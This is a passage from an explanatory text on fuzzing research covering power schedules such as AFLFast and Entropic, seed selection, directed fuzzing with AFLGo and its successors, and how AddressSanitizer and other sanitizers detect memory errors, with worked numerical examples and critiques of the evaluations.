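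Part of PrescientFuzz's gain came from dropping LibAFL's usual rule for choosing seeds, since choosing them at random also beat that rule in the long run. PrescientFuzz tended to cover more code than random choice on 14 programs and less on eight. The experiment measured only coverage, so it does not show whether PrescientFuzz finds more bugs.

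## Experiments that change which inputs get more mutations

After a day of fuzzing, a corpus may hold thousands of seeds, and the fuzzer has to divide its runs among them. It chooses which seed to mutate next and how many mutations to make from it. The number of mutations is the seed's energy, and the rule that sets it is the power schedule. In the version of "bad!" with 1,000 useless seeds, choosing seeds uniformly took about 770 million runs, while always choosing the newest took about a million. On a real program nobody knows which seed is useful, so researchers have tried various ways of guessing from the coverage record.

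### AFL's default rules

AFL goes through its queue of seeds oldest first, but mostly mutates a favoured subset of small files that the program processes quickly. Choosing this subset is called culling, although AFL deletes nothing. According to Fioraldi and colleagues, while favoured seeds are waiting, AFL skips a seed outside the subset 99% of the time. When none are waiting, it skips seeds outside the subset 95% of the time if it has already mutated them and 75% of the time if it has not.

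AFL then calculates the seed's energy. It multiplies a basic score by a factor of 0.1 to 3 for speed and a factor of 0.25 to 3 for the number of map entries the seed fills. Seeds found recently and seeds many mutations removed from the original files each get a bonus.

The number of mutations AFL gives a seed barely depends on how many turns the seed has already had. A seed that has produced nothing in ten turns gets about as many mutations on the eleventh as it did before. Böhme and colleagues observed in their work on Markov chains that AFL often made 80,000 inputs from a seed in one turn, which took about a minute.

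### Fuzzing as a Markov chain

Böhme and colleagues built AFLFast, a variant of AFL, to distribute mutations among seeds more effectively, and used a Markov chain to explain why it should work. A Markov chain is a random process in which the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state. Here the states are paths through the program, and the transition probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that one mutation of the seed for path i produces an input that follows path j. Finding path j from that seed therefore takes 1/pᵢⱼ mutations on average.

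Suppose the current seed for the "bad!" program is "bill", which has only the first character right. A one-character mutation has a 1/1,024 chance of changing the second character to "a". It leaves the path unchanged about three quarters of the time, and about a quarter of the time it replaces the "b", so the new input takes the path for inputs whose first character is wrong.

If a fuzzer always mutated its latest input, regardless of which path that input took, the share of time it spent on each path would settle to a fixed value. Together, these shares are called the stationary distribution. The fuzzer would spend most of its time on a few common paths, often the ones that reject invalid input. Böhme and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in compiled programs. About 10% of the paths received between 1,000 and 100,000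 inputs each, while 30% received only one.

The model is a simplification because it uses the seed kept for a path to represent every input that runs that path, even though those inputs can have different chances of reaching a new path. The chain also changes whenever the fuzzer discovers a path.

Constant energy can waste runs on too many mutations per seed or on the wrong seeds. If a fuzzer makes 65,536 mutations of each seed in the "bad!" program, it uses about 262,000 inputs to get through four steps that together need only 4,096 on average. With 512 mutations per turn, it wastes fewer runs on each seed but still chooses the wrong seeds. In an example that starts from "ball", the search takes eleven turns, 45% of all the inputs run the path that fails at the first character, and the seed one step from the crash gets only two turns.

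The ideal energy is 1/pᵢⱼ, but the fuzzer has no value for this probability. It can instead start with a single mutation and double the number at each turn. After ten turns the seed has received 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 mutations, almost exactly the average needed for one step of "bad!". If the fuzzer also skips seeds whose paths have received more inputs than average, it finds the crash after about 4,000 inputs.

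### The exponential schedule

AFLFast's own schedule combines doubling with a penalty for common paths:

```
energy(i) = min( (α(i) / β) × 2^s(i) / f(i),  M )
```

- α(i) is the energy AFL would have given the seed for path i.
- β is a constant greater than 1 that keeps the first turns short.
- s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen this seed.
- f(i) is the number of generated inputs, from any seed, that have run path i.
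- M is an upper limit, about 160,000 in AFL.

In an example with invented numbers, a fuzzer has two seeds for an image decoder. The decoder rejects seed A as invalid, as it has done with 100,000 other inputs. It accepts seed B, which follows a path that only 20 inputs have taken. The fuzzer has chosen each seed five times, and α/β is 1,000 for both.

| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that ran the path, f | 100,000 | 20 |
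| Previous turns, s | 5 | 5 |
| Energy | 1,000 × 32 / 100,000 = 0.32 | 1,000 × 32 / 20 = 1,600 |

Seed A gets less than one mutation and seed B gets 1,600. If a tenth of B's mutations run B's own path again and no other seed adds to the count, f rises from 20 to 180, and B's energy on the next turn falls to 1,000 × 64 / 180, or about 356. On the turn after that, f is about 216 and the energy rises to about 590. The numerator doubles each turn, so a seed's energy grows only when f increases by less than a factor of two.

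AFLFast also reorders the queue so that seeds that have been fuzzed few times and that follow rarely run paths come first. It does not change AFL's mutations or its rule for keeping inputs. Böhme and colleagues argue that it can therefore find only what AFL would eventually find, though it finds it sooner.

### Results on binary tools

The AFLFast experiments used GNU binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled programs, and started every run from an empty file. On nm, one of these tools, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in eight runs of 24 hours. It found six of them between 3.8 and 14.1 times faster than AFL. The largest gain was on a vulnerability that took AFL 12.2 hours on average and AFLFast 52 minutes. AFL never found the other three, which took AFLFast between 3.9 and 5.5 hours.

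Böhme and colleagues traced the crashes in nm to their causes by hand, so these figures are counts of faults and are more trustworthy than crash totals. For the other tools, they counted only crashes that AFL classifies as "unique". On objdump, AFLFast produced 30 of these in six hours and AFL produced none. Neither fuzzer crashed readelf, size or strings.

Further tests on nm compared six schedules, again by unique crashes. The exponential schedule came first, with the version that leaves out common paths a close second. The schedule with a low constant energy found the most crashes early on, because the fuzzer moved quickly from seed to seed, but after 24 hours this schedule beat only AFL's own. Changing both the seed order and the energy produced almost twice as many crashes as changing the energy alone.

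A team in the DARPA competition ran AFL and AFLFast on 150 of the competition's programs and measured an average 19-fold speed-up for AFLFast. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL found four that AFLFast missed. If AFLFast changes only when a fault is found, those four errors show that it sometimes finds faults later than AFL does.

In a longer version of their paper, Böhme and colleagues also compared AFLFast with the white-box tool KLEE. KLEE found six of its nine known benchmark errors sooner, but AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE did not. Across 50 programs, AFLFast covered an average of 82% of lines and KLEE covered 78%.

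### The re-test with other seeds

Klees and colleagues tested AFLFast in the same experiments in which they ran AFL without coverage tracking. Their version of AFL had already adopted some of AFLFast's ideas, so a smaller gap between the two than in AFLFast's original tests would not be surprising. The table gives the median number of unique crashes.

| Program | AFL, empty file | AFLFast, empty file | AFL, valid seed | AFLFast, valid seed |
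|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

With an empty file as the seed, the original result held up on all three binary tools. With a small compiled program as the seed, AFLFast's lead on nm disappeared (p = 0.83), and its lead on objdump shrank to one crash. AFLFast had no significant advantage on FFmpeg with an empty file, nor on gif2png, another image program.

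One possible reason, based on the model, is that almost every mutation of an empty file ends on a path that rejects it, so a schedule that gives fewer mutations to inputs on common paths can avoid a lot of waste. A valid file already runs some of the rarer paths. The lead on cxxfilt remained after the change of seed, which is consistent with this explanation because the "valid" seed there was just 16 random letters, digits and underscores. But Klees and colleagues did not test the explanation.

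Which fuzzer found more crashes also depended on how long the experiment ran. When fuzzing of nm started from three real files, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes after six hours and AFL had none. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant.

Crash counts also exaggerated AFLFast's advantage. On cxxfilt, AFLFast produced far more unique crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but when Klees and colleagues counted the underlying bugs, AFLFast found only slightly more per run (p = 0.066). The times for individual vulnerabilities in nm are unaffected because they didn't rely on crash counts, though it remains unclear how much of that speed-up would persist with a better seed.

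### Random energy as a competitor

Fioraldi and colleagues tested AFL's energy rule, culling and queue order in the same series of experiments as hit counts. Again, the bug scores are comparable only within one experiment.

| Experiment | Version | Bug score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Random | 93.52 |
| | AFL's rule | 90.51 |
| | Highest value for every seed | 88.88 |
| | AFL's rule without the bonus for new seeds | 87.63 |
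| | Lowest value for every seed | 81.06 |
| Culling | No preference for small, fast seeds | 90.14 |
| | AFL's rule | 87.00 |
| | No culling | 81.94 |
| Order | Newest first | 90.33 |
| | AFL's rule, oldest first | 82.94 |
| | Random | 82.94 |

Drawing each seed's energy at random between the lowest and highest values AFL allows gave a better average than AFL's calculation. However, random energy performed best on only three programs, and its lead was statistically significant only on PHP. AFL's rule found more bugs on FFmpeg, the kind of large, slow program where unproductive runs waste the most time. The experiment gives no sign that AFL's elaborate rule is worth having on ordinary libraries, though it does not establish that random energy is better in general.

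Fioraldi and colleagues point out that a schedule compared only with AFL may beat AFL without beating random energy, and they recommend including the random version in future tests. None of the six schedules in the AFLFast experiments was random.

Culling helped on average. Without it, AFL found two bugs in the image library Grok, while the other versions found six, apparently because AFL kept mutating nearly identical seeds. But on PHP and the PDF library Poppler, AFL found significantly more bugs without culling. Preferring small, fast seeds lowered the score, possibly because larger seeds put the program into states that edge coverage doesn't record but that are needed to reach new code.

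Newest-first order resembles the ideal rule for "bad!", where each new seed is one step closer to the crash. It did well on PHP and Grok but reduced coverage on mruby, an interpreter for a version of Ruby. Fioraldi and colleagues suggest alternating between the two orders for the first few hours and then keeping whichever has worked better.

### Entropic: favouring seeds with varied results

AFLFast sets the number of mutations a seed gets according to how common the seed's path is. Entropic, a later schedule, uses how varied the results are when the fuzzer mutates the seed. *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (Böhme, Manès and Cha, 2020) treats fuzzing as a way of learning what a program does. Mutating a seed reveals little about the program if the result is nearly always the same.

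They measure this with Shannon's entropy, the average amount of information in a random observation:

```
H = − sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)
```

Here pᵢ is the probability that a mutation of the seed produces behaviour i. The "bad!" program shows what the formula rewards. If each path counts as one behaviour, and we ignore the rare mutations that supply the next correct character, the four seeds have these values:

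| Seed | Where its mutations go | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No correct start | All stay on the same path | 0 |
| Begins with "b" | 3/4 stay, 1/4 fall back | 0.56 |
| Begins with "ba" | 1/2 stay, 1/4 fall back to each of two paths | 1.04 |
| Begins with "bad" | 1/4 on each of four paths | 1.39 |

The seed one step from the crash has the highest entropy, so the fuzzer gives it the most energy without needing any information about the fourth check.

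In a real program, each input runs many branches, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Entropic divides each probability by the total before applying the formula. It estimates pᵢ as Yᵢ/n, where n is the number of inputs made from the seed and Yᵢ is the number of those inputs that showed behaviour i. The seed's energy then determines how likely the fuzzer is to choose it.

The version of the paper that Fraser introduced to a wider readership in 2023 states a theorem connecting entropy with the rate at which blind fuzzing discovers new behaviour. The rate is an average over an endless campaign in which late discoveries count for less. Grey-box fuzzing changes its overall probabilities whenever it keeps a seed, but the probabilities for mutating any one seed stay fixed, so the paper applies the idea to each seed separately. The simple estimate gives no weight to behaviour that has never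 occurred, so a seed with varied but familiar results can score well and still lead to no new behaviour.

Böhme (2020) proposed adding the *Entropic* schedule to libFuzzer. It gives more weight to seeds that have revealed information about rare features of the program. On most programs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, the new version reached the same coverage as the existing one in less than half the time. It also usually found the same errors much faster and in more of the runs. The full evaluation used more than 250 programs and over two CPU years. These are the developers' own figures, but LLVM made Entropic the default in libFuzzer after an independent evaluation.

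### Choosing seeds before and during a campaign

People can also supply fewer seeds, so that each can get more mutations. When they have thousands of sample files, they can use corpus distillation, the method that inspired AFL, to find a small subset that runs all the same code. *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert et al., 2014) and *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera et al., 2021) both study this selection.

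Finding the smallest subset is an instance of the set cover problem, which takes too long to solve exactly for large collections. Tools therefore usually start with the file that covers the most code, then repeatedly add the file that covers the most new code. Suppose three files cover edges 2–5, 1–3 and 4–6. This greedy method takes the first file because it covers four edges, then has to add both of the others to cover edges 1 and 6, even though the second and third files alone cover all six edges.

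Papers often describe their seeds vaguely. Of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues examined, nine assumed a valid set of seeds without saying where it came from, and another ten left unclear whether their seeds were valid. Given how much the seed changed the result on nm, these omissions make it hard to judge whether a reported improvement would hold with other seeds.

The corpus keeps growing during fuzzing, even when the starting inputs are carefully chosen. *RandSet* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this seed explosion. It found that AFL++, which inherited AFL's culling, selected from the whole corpus rather than its favoured subset in more than 98% of its choices on FuzzBench programs. Selection tools such as afl-cmin are too slow to run before every choice, and they always return the same subset for the same corpus.

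RandSet computes a different random subset of the corpus each time, and each subset still covers all the features of the whole corpus. The features are points at the border of the explored code, used because there are fewer of them than edges. On FuzzBench programs, the subset held 6% of the seeds on average. Adding RandSet raised coverage by 3.6% in AFL++, 3.6% in Centipede and 7.7% in LibAFL. On a separate set of programs, the gain in AFL++ was 16.6%. On Magma, RandSet triggered up to seven more known bugs than the best competing fuzzer. RandSet both changes the features and adds randomness, so we can't tell from the comparison with AFL++ which change produced the gain.

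### Learning which seeds pay off

Another approach uses the results of earlier turns to decide which seeds to mutate more. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide money between trying several slot machines to learn their unknown odds and playing the one that has paid best so far. For a fuzzer, each seed is a machine and each mutation is a play.

Woo and colleagues applied this to black-box fuzzing, with crashes as the reward. Böhme and colleagues object that this steers the fuzzer towards errors it has already found, since a seed that has crashed the program once tends to crash it again in the same way. A grey-box fuzzer can avoid this problem by using new coverage as the reward, but a path is new only once. A seed that has led to many new paths may have none left to find nearby, so its past results can be a poor guide to its future ones.

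Recent work still treats choosing a seed and setting its energy (the number of mutations it gets) as separate problems. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) tested each alone in a fuzzer that aims at chosen code, and concluded that both were necessary.

The choice of seed matters more when each turn is expensive. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) uses AI agents to investigate seeds, which takes well over an hour and costs about $20 per seed. It compared three ways of choosing seeds, each with a budget of $1,000. When seeds were chosen for diversity, 99.0% of the resulting test scenarios passed a check that rejects overlap with earlier ones, compared with 90.2% for random choice and 83.2% for newest first. Choosing for diversity was also the cheapest, at $18.80 per seed against $22.40 for newest first, so the budget covered about 53 seeds instead of 45. The pass rates show how well each method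 avoided repeated work, which the diversity method was designed to do, but they don't show whether it found more bugs.

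## Experiments that steer the search toward chosen code

AFLFast and Entropic don't favour any particular part of a program, but people who run fuzzers often suspect that one part is more likely to contain bugs. At the end of 2011, a commit added just over 500 lines to the encryption library OpenSSL, which now has almost half a million lines. The new code contained Heartbleed, a flaw that lets an attacker read a server's memory, and nobody noticed it for two years. A fuzzer that concentrated on the new code might have found it sooner.

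Directed grey-box fuzzing starts from chosen code locations, or goals, and gives more mutations to seeds whose execution comes near them. The goals may be lines changed by a patch, functions named in a crash report, or statements that another tool has flagged as risky. Earlier directed tools were mostly white-box and solved the branch conditions on the way to a goal. In 2017, Böhme, Pham and colleagues introduced the grey-box version in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* and built it into AFL as AFLGo.

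### How AFLGo measures distance

AFLGo does most of its analysis when it compiles the program. It extracts the call graph, which records which functions call which, and a control-flow graph for each function. The distance between two functions is the smallest number of calls that leads from one to the other. If a function can reach several goals at distances d₁, d₂ and so on, AFLGo combines them:

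```
distance = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …)
```

A function two calls away from each of two goals gets a distance of 1 / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. A function one call from one goal and three from the other gets 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, so AFLGo treats it as closer. An ordinary average would give 2 for both.

Böhme and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but a true harmonic mean would also multiply the result by the number of goals. Leaving out that factor gives a shorter distance to functions that can reach more goals. A function two calls from a single goal has a distance of 2, which drops to 1 if it is also two calls from a second goal.

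AFLGo then gives each block a distance. A goal block gets 0. A block that calls one or more functions leading to a goal gets ten times the smallest of those functions' distances. Any other block gets the number of steps to such a calling block plus that block's distance. If it can reach several, AFLGo combines the results with the formula above. A seed's distance is the average distance of all the blocks it runs.

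Suppose an image viewer's `main` function calls `load`, which calls `decode`, which calls `unpack`, which calls `copy`. The goal is to reach a changed line in `copy`.

| Block | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `main`: calls `load` | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| `load`: checks the header | 1 + 20 | 21 |
| `load`: calls `decode` | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| `decode`: checks the image size | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| `decode`: calls `unpack` | 10 × 1 | 10 |

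Seed A has an invalid header and runs only the first two blocks, so its distance is (30 + 21) / 2 = 25.5. Seed B has a valid header but an impossible size. It runs the first four blocks, so its distance is 82 / 4 = 20.5.

### From exploring to exploiting

AFLGo rescales these distances so that the closest seed in the corpus gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. It then multiplies the energy AFL would have given each seed by a factor that depends on distance and time. The published formulas simplify to:

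```
temperature = 20^(−t / tx)
factor      = 32^((1 − temperature) × (1 − 2 × rescaled distance))
```

Here t is the time since the start, and tx is the time at which the user wants the fuzzer to concentrate on the closest seeds. If tx is 20 hours and AFL would give each seed 1,000 mutations, the two seeds receive:

| Time | Temperature | Seed A (farthest) | Seed B (closest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
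| 5 hours | 0.47 | 161 | 6,200 |
| 10 hours | 0.22 | 68 | 14,700 |
| 20 hours | 0.05 | 37 | 26,900 |

This method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. AFLGo begins by exploring because the closest seed may not lead to the goal. A short route may depend on a branch that no input can take, while a longer route works.

Averaging over all blocks can also misdirect the search. Suppose seed C gets as far as seed B but also switches on ten options, which run ten more blocks in `main` at distances from 31 to 40. Its average distance rises to 31.2, so AFLGo treats it as farther from the target than seed A, which fails at the header. At 20 hours, seed A would receive more than 30 times as many mutations as seed C.

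### AFLGo's results

Böhme and colleagues compared AFLGo with AFL on ten known vulnerabilities in the image library LibPNG and in binutils. As goals, they used the functions in the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of eight hours per vulnerability. These are five of the results:

| Vulnerability | AFLGo, mean time | AFL, mean time | Successful runs, AFLGo / AFL |
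|---|---|---|---|
| LibPNG, 2015-8540 | 26 seconds | 4 min 34 s | 20 / 20 |
| LibPNG, 2011-3328 | 40 minutes | 3 hours | 20 / 18 |
| binutils, 2016-4492 | 9 minutes | 16 minutes | 20 / 20 |
| binutils, 2016-4490 | 93 seconds | 59 seconds | 20 / 20 |
| binutils, 2016-6131 | 5 h 53 min | 7 h 19 min | 6 / 2 |

AFLGo was 3 to 11 times faster on LibPNG and usually 1.5 to 2 times faster on binutils. But the schedule can't explain all of this speedup. Böhme and colleagues set tx to seven hours, and by their formula a seed's energy can differ from AFL's by at most about 1% 26 seconds into a run, and by at most about 24% nine minutes in. Yet AFLGo had its largest advantage on the vulnerability it found in 26 seconds. The cause may be some other difference between the two builds, or a setting that differed from the description. Running AFLGo with randomly placed goals would have helped to separate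 these explanations.

AFLGo also did well against Katch, a directed white-box tool based on symbolic execution. AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs, while Katch did not find it within 24 hours. On Katch's own benchmark of patches to binutils and diffutils, AFLGo used one processor core and reached 223 changed blocks that the existing tests had missed, while Katch used four cores and reached 198. The tools had only 139 of these blocks in common, so together they reached 282. Katch could solve difficult conditions, while AFLGo could try many routes quickly.

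BugRedux, another white-box tool, reproduced two of seven known crashes, while AFLGo reproduced six. BugRedux works best with the complete sequence of function calls before a crash. In this test it received only the stack trace, which leaves out functions that had already returned, but real crash reports often contain nothing more.

AFLGo found 39 previously unreported bugs, which received 17 CVE identifiers, the numbers used in the public register of vulnerabilities. Thirteen of the bugs and seven of the identifiers came from the Katch benchmark. The rest came from recent changes to open-source projects, which Böhme and colleagues tested by adding AFLGo to OSS-Fuzz. In the XML library libxml2, AFLGo found four buffer overflows. Two of these were old bugs that developers had fixed in the code that parses one kind of name but not in the code for a more general kind.

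Böhme and colleagues credit 12 of the 13 bugs from the Katch benchmark to AFLGo's directed search, because seven had a target in their stack trace and five were close to one. The comparison did not include AFL, so it doesn't show that AFL would have missed these bugs.

### Pruning, selective coverage and many goals

Later tools use the goal in other ways. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main approaches with a function that reaches the goal only if a number n is greater than 42. A distance-based fuzzer such as AFLGo records how close each run came to the goal. A pruning fuzzer stops the run as soon as n fails the check. A mutation-based fuzzer infers from the inputs that passed the check that n must be greater than 42, and changes its mutations to match.

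Beacon (2022) is a fuzzer that prunes runs, stopping them once they can no longer reach the chosen code. This leaves time for more inputs. If 90% of runs can be stopped halfway through, the program's total running time falls by 45%. The overall saving is smaller because pruning doesn't speed up creating inputs or resetting the program between runs.

Pruning also depends on finding every route to the goal. In the Katch benchmark, more than half of the changed blocks could be reached only through indirect jumps and calls, such as calls through function pointers, whose destinations are set while the program runs. AFLGo's graphs did not contain these routes. A missing route makes AFLGo's distances less accurate, but it could make a pruning fuzzer stop runs that would reach the goal.

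DAFL and SelectFuzz (both 2023) record coverage only in code that their analysis connects to the target, a technique called selective instrumentation. The fuzzer doesn't save inputs that only reach new code elsewhere, so it can spend more mutations on relevant seeds.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed *FishFuzz* for programs with thousands of goals. They argue that a single combined distance hides too much information. Suppose one seed is at distances 1, 3 and 3 from three goals, and another is at distances 3, 2 and 2. Their harmonic means are 1.8 and 2.25, so a directed fuzzer prefers the first seed, although the second is closer to two of the goals. The fuzzer keeps this preference even after it has thoroughly tested the first goal.

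FishFuzz keeps a separate distance for each function that contains goals and favours the seed closest to each unexplored function. When it has found no new function for 30 minutes, it tries to reach as many goals as possible within the functions it has found. Later it gives priority to goals that few inputs have reached. Zheng and colleagues used every sanitizer check as a goal, more than 20,000 in the largest program. Sanitizers add checks throughout a program, so this use is closer to general bug finding than to testing one suspect patch. FishFuzz reproduced 45 known bugs, 33 of them faster than competing tools, and found 25 new ones.

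### Does distance identify the useful seeds?

*An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine versions of AFLGo, each with a different distance measure, on six known vulnerabilities, with ten runs of 24 hours each. The version using an arithmetic mean exposed the bugs 1.5 times faster on average than the one using AFLGo's own formula, but no difference between versions was statistically significant. Measuring distances more finely didn't help.

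Wen and colleagues also traced each crashing input back through the seeds that led to it. These inputs seldom came from the seed closest to the goal, and more often from one slightly farther away. Distance measures the number of steps to the goal, but not how hard the conditions along the way are to satisfy. A seed five blocks away that faces only easy checks may be a better starting point than a seed one block away that still has to get past a checksum.

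The comparison between versions was a weak test, however, because Wen and colleagues set tx to 21 hours. With the ordinary average, AFLGo exposed four of the six bugs in less than three hours on average. By then, the schedule could at most triple a seed's energy, so the choice of distance had little time to affect the search. Tracing the crashes gives better evidence against distance, though it covers only six bugs.

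Some newer tools try to make distance reflect how hard a goal is to reach. *AFLGopher* (2025) predicts whether an input can take each branch and includes the prediction in the distance. The paper reports that the tool reaches goals and exposes bugs significantly faster than earlier directed fuzzers. *Attention Distance* (2025) replaces AFLGo's distance with one taken from a language model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly the model relates parts of a text to each other.

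### Comparisons with modern undirected fuzzers

A new directed fuzzer that beats AFLGo may still be no better than ordinary fuzzing. Most directed fuzzers build on AFL or AFLGo and lack later improvements such as CmpLog, and their evaluations often compare them with equally old tools. In the *HF-DGF* (2025) evaluation, for example, AFL++ triggered only one of the vulnerabilities, probably because of its configuration, so the paper left it out of the results table. The only undirected fuzzer left in the table was a 2020 version of AFL.

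Geretto and colleagues rebuilt several directed methods on LibAFL, gave them all the same program analysis, and included build time in the comparison. AFLGo's original rules did better than the newer ones, but no directed method matched undirected LibAFL on the benchmarks overall.

They give several reasons why gains measured on old fuzzers may disappear on newer ones. CmpLog already solves many of the comparisons that block the way to a goal, so directing the search as well may take extra time and add nothing. Extra work is also less noticeable on a slow fuzzer. Adding 20 microseconds to direct the search makes a 500-microsecond run 4% longer, but a 50-microsecond run 40% longer.

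These results are the most relevant evidence on whether directed methods are worth using today, and they are unfavourable. They don't rule out gains on individual bugs, and a reimplemented method may perform worse than the original. In their earlier comparison with Katch, Böhme and colleagues warned that such experiments compare two implementations rather than the ideas behind them.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* how experimental choices affect the results. They compared five directed fuzzers, including AFLGo and Beacon, on 12 known bugs, using 30 CPU years. A small change in the rule for deciding whether a crash was the intended bug could substantially change a fuzzer's measured speed. Only five of the 14 papers they reviewed described this step well enough for others to repeat it. Many papers also left out the time spent analysing the program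 before fuzzing, which can exceed the fuzzing time.

Runs that never find the bug are a further problem, because Böhme and colleagues counted each one as eight hours, the time limit. On vulnerability 2016-6131, 14 of AFLGo's 20 runs and 18 of AFL's 20 failed. The reported means imply that successful runs took about an hour with either fuzzer, so the gap of almost an hour and a half between the means mainly reflects how often each fuzzer succeeded. A different time limit would have changed the gap.

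Kim and colleagues recommend survival analysis, which was developed for such incomplete observations and treats a run without a result as lasting at least eight hours. They also argue that the usual Mann-Whitney test can't handle these runs. *BullsEye* (2026), which describes a directed fuzzer for firmware, drops the test for this reason but still uses the time limit as the time for each failed run when calculating averages.

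Directed fuzzing may have its best chance of beating undirected fuzzing when developers want to test every new commit and can't wait a day for each result. *Directed or Undirected*, a registered report, proposes comparing the two in this setting. Most directed fuzzers must recompile the program for each new goal, and build time matters more when tests are short. Ten minutes of extra analysis adds little to a 24-hour run but would use up a ten-minute test.

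### Choosing the goal

AFLGo uses graphs to calculate distances, but the graphs don't show which line is suspicious. The target has to come from elsewhere, and many experiments use the location of a known bug. This is realistic when a developer has a stack trace and wants to reproduce the crash. It provides little evidence about searching for unknown bugs, where the target is a guess and a wrong guess directs mutations toward code without bugs. Even for a known bug, the public description may not identify the faulty line, and Kim and colleagues warn that choosing a slightly different line can change the result significantly.

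Weissberg, Möller and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 papers on directed fuzzing and found that 11 took their goals from earlier papers, stack traces or other outside sources. They then tested, independently of any fuzzer, methods for choosing goals. Each method ranked the code in 97 OSS-Fuzz projects, and they checked how well the rankings identified the code involved in more than 1,600 known crashes.

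Simple software metrics, such as the vulnerability scores from the tool Leopard, did best. They clearly beat two common choices, recently changed code and code with sanitizer checks, and the language model CodeT5+ came close to matching them. Software metrics can be computed without understanding what the code is for, so part of choosing the target can also be automated. The test did not measure whether a fuzzer guided by these rankings would find bugs faster. Recently changed code can still be a sensible target for a developer checking whether today's patch is safe, since that developer has already decided which code to test.

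## Tests of sanitizers, which make silent faults visible

A fuzzer that detects only crashes misses many memory errors that attackers can use, because the program keeps running normally after they occur. Sanitizers, checks the compiler adds to the program, turn these errors into visible failures.

### Why memory errors often go unnoticed

Programs in C and C++ request memory in blocks called buffers, and neither language stops a program from reading or writing past the end of one. The processor blocks an access only if the program has no permission to use that page of memory, which is usually 4,096 bytes long. If a program reads at offset 13 of a 13-byte buffer, it reads one byte past the end, because offsets start at zero. Memory allocators usually start every buffer at a multiple of eight, so the extra byte is unused padding. The read returns some value and the program continues.

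A read past the end of a buffer returns whatever lies beyond it, which may be a password. A write past the end, like the 17-byte name in the earlier example, may crash the program much later or not at all. A program may also free a buffer and then keep using it. The old contents are often still there, so the program can still seem to work normally.

### How AddressSanitizer works

AddressSanitizer detects both kinds of error. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues described its design in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). The tool keeps a table called shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. The shadow byte is 0 if the program may use all eight bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 if it may use only the first k, and negative if it may use none.

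Before each access of one, two or four bytes, the inserted code does the equivalent of this:

```
shadow = table[address / 8, rounded down]
if shadow ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + size > shadow:
    report the error and stop
```

For an eight-byte access, the code only has to check that the shadow byte is 0. The real calculation also adds a constant to locate the table in memory.

If the 13-byte buffer starts at address 1000, the shadow memory around it looks like this:

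| Addresses | Contents | Shadow byte |
|---|---|---|
| 992–999 | Guard zone | Negative |
| 1000–1007 | Offsets 0 to 7 of the buffer | 0 |
| 1008–1015 | Offsets 8 to 12, then three unused bytes | 5 |
| 1016–1023 | Guard zone | Negative |

A one-byte read at offset 12 uses address 1012, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. Since 4 + 1 is not greater than 5, the program continues. A read at offset 13 uses address 1013, which leaves a remainder of 5. Since 5 + 1 is greater than 5, AddressSanitizer reports the error and stops the program.

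The guard zones (Serebryany and colleagues call them redzones) are unusable bytes on both sides of every buffer. Without them, another buffer could start at address 1016, and a read at offset 16 of the first buffer would return valid data from the second. By default, the zones around dynamically allocated buffers are 128 bytes long. AddressSanitizer also puts guard zones around global variables and the temporary variables a function keeps on the stack.

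When the program frees a buffer, AddressSanitizer marks the whole buffer as unusable and puts it in quarantine, a queue that holds 256 MB by default. The allocator can't reuse the buffer until it leaves the queue, so any instrumented access to it before then triggers a report.

In ten months of testing the Chromium browser, AddressSanitizer detected more than 300 previously unknown bugs. Of these, 210 were uses of freed memory and 73 were overflows of dynamically allocated buffers. The reports came mainly from Chromium's existing tests and from fuzzing.

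### Other sanitizers

*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) lists several related tools in the LLVM compiler. MemorySanitizer detects when a program uses memory before storing a value in it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer looks for operations whose result the language does not define, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. ThreadSanitizer detects data races, in which two threads use the same data without coordination and at least one changes it, and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever.

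A single build can't always include all these checks. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer use shadow memory for different purposes, so a developer who wants both usually has to build and fuzz the program twice.

### What the checks cost

Serebryany and colleagues measured AddressSanitizer on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs for comparing processor speed. The programs took 73% longer on average, and the two slowest took about 2.6 times as long. Total memory use rose by a factor of 3.37 with the quarantine switched off, mostly because of the guard zones. Valgrind, an older checking tool that needs no recompilation, slows the same programs about twentyfold, although it detects a different set of errors. LLVM's current *AddressSanitizer* documentation lists a typical slowdown of 2x.

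Fuzzing usually costs more than this. Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Sand*, replayed a million generated inputs on each of 12 programs, with and without sanitizers:

| Sanitizer | Average slowdown | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 3.6 times | 2.4–6.0 |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | 2.0 times | 1.1–3.1 |
| MemorySanitizer | 45.5 times | 11.7–68.4 |

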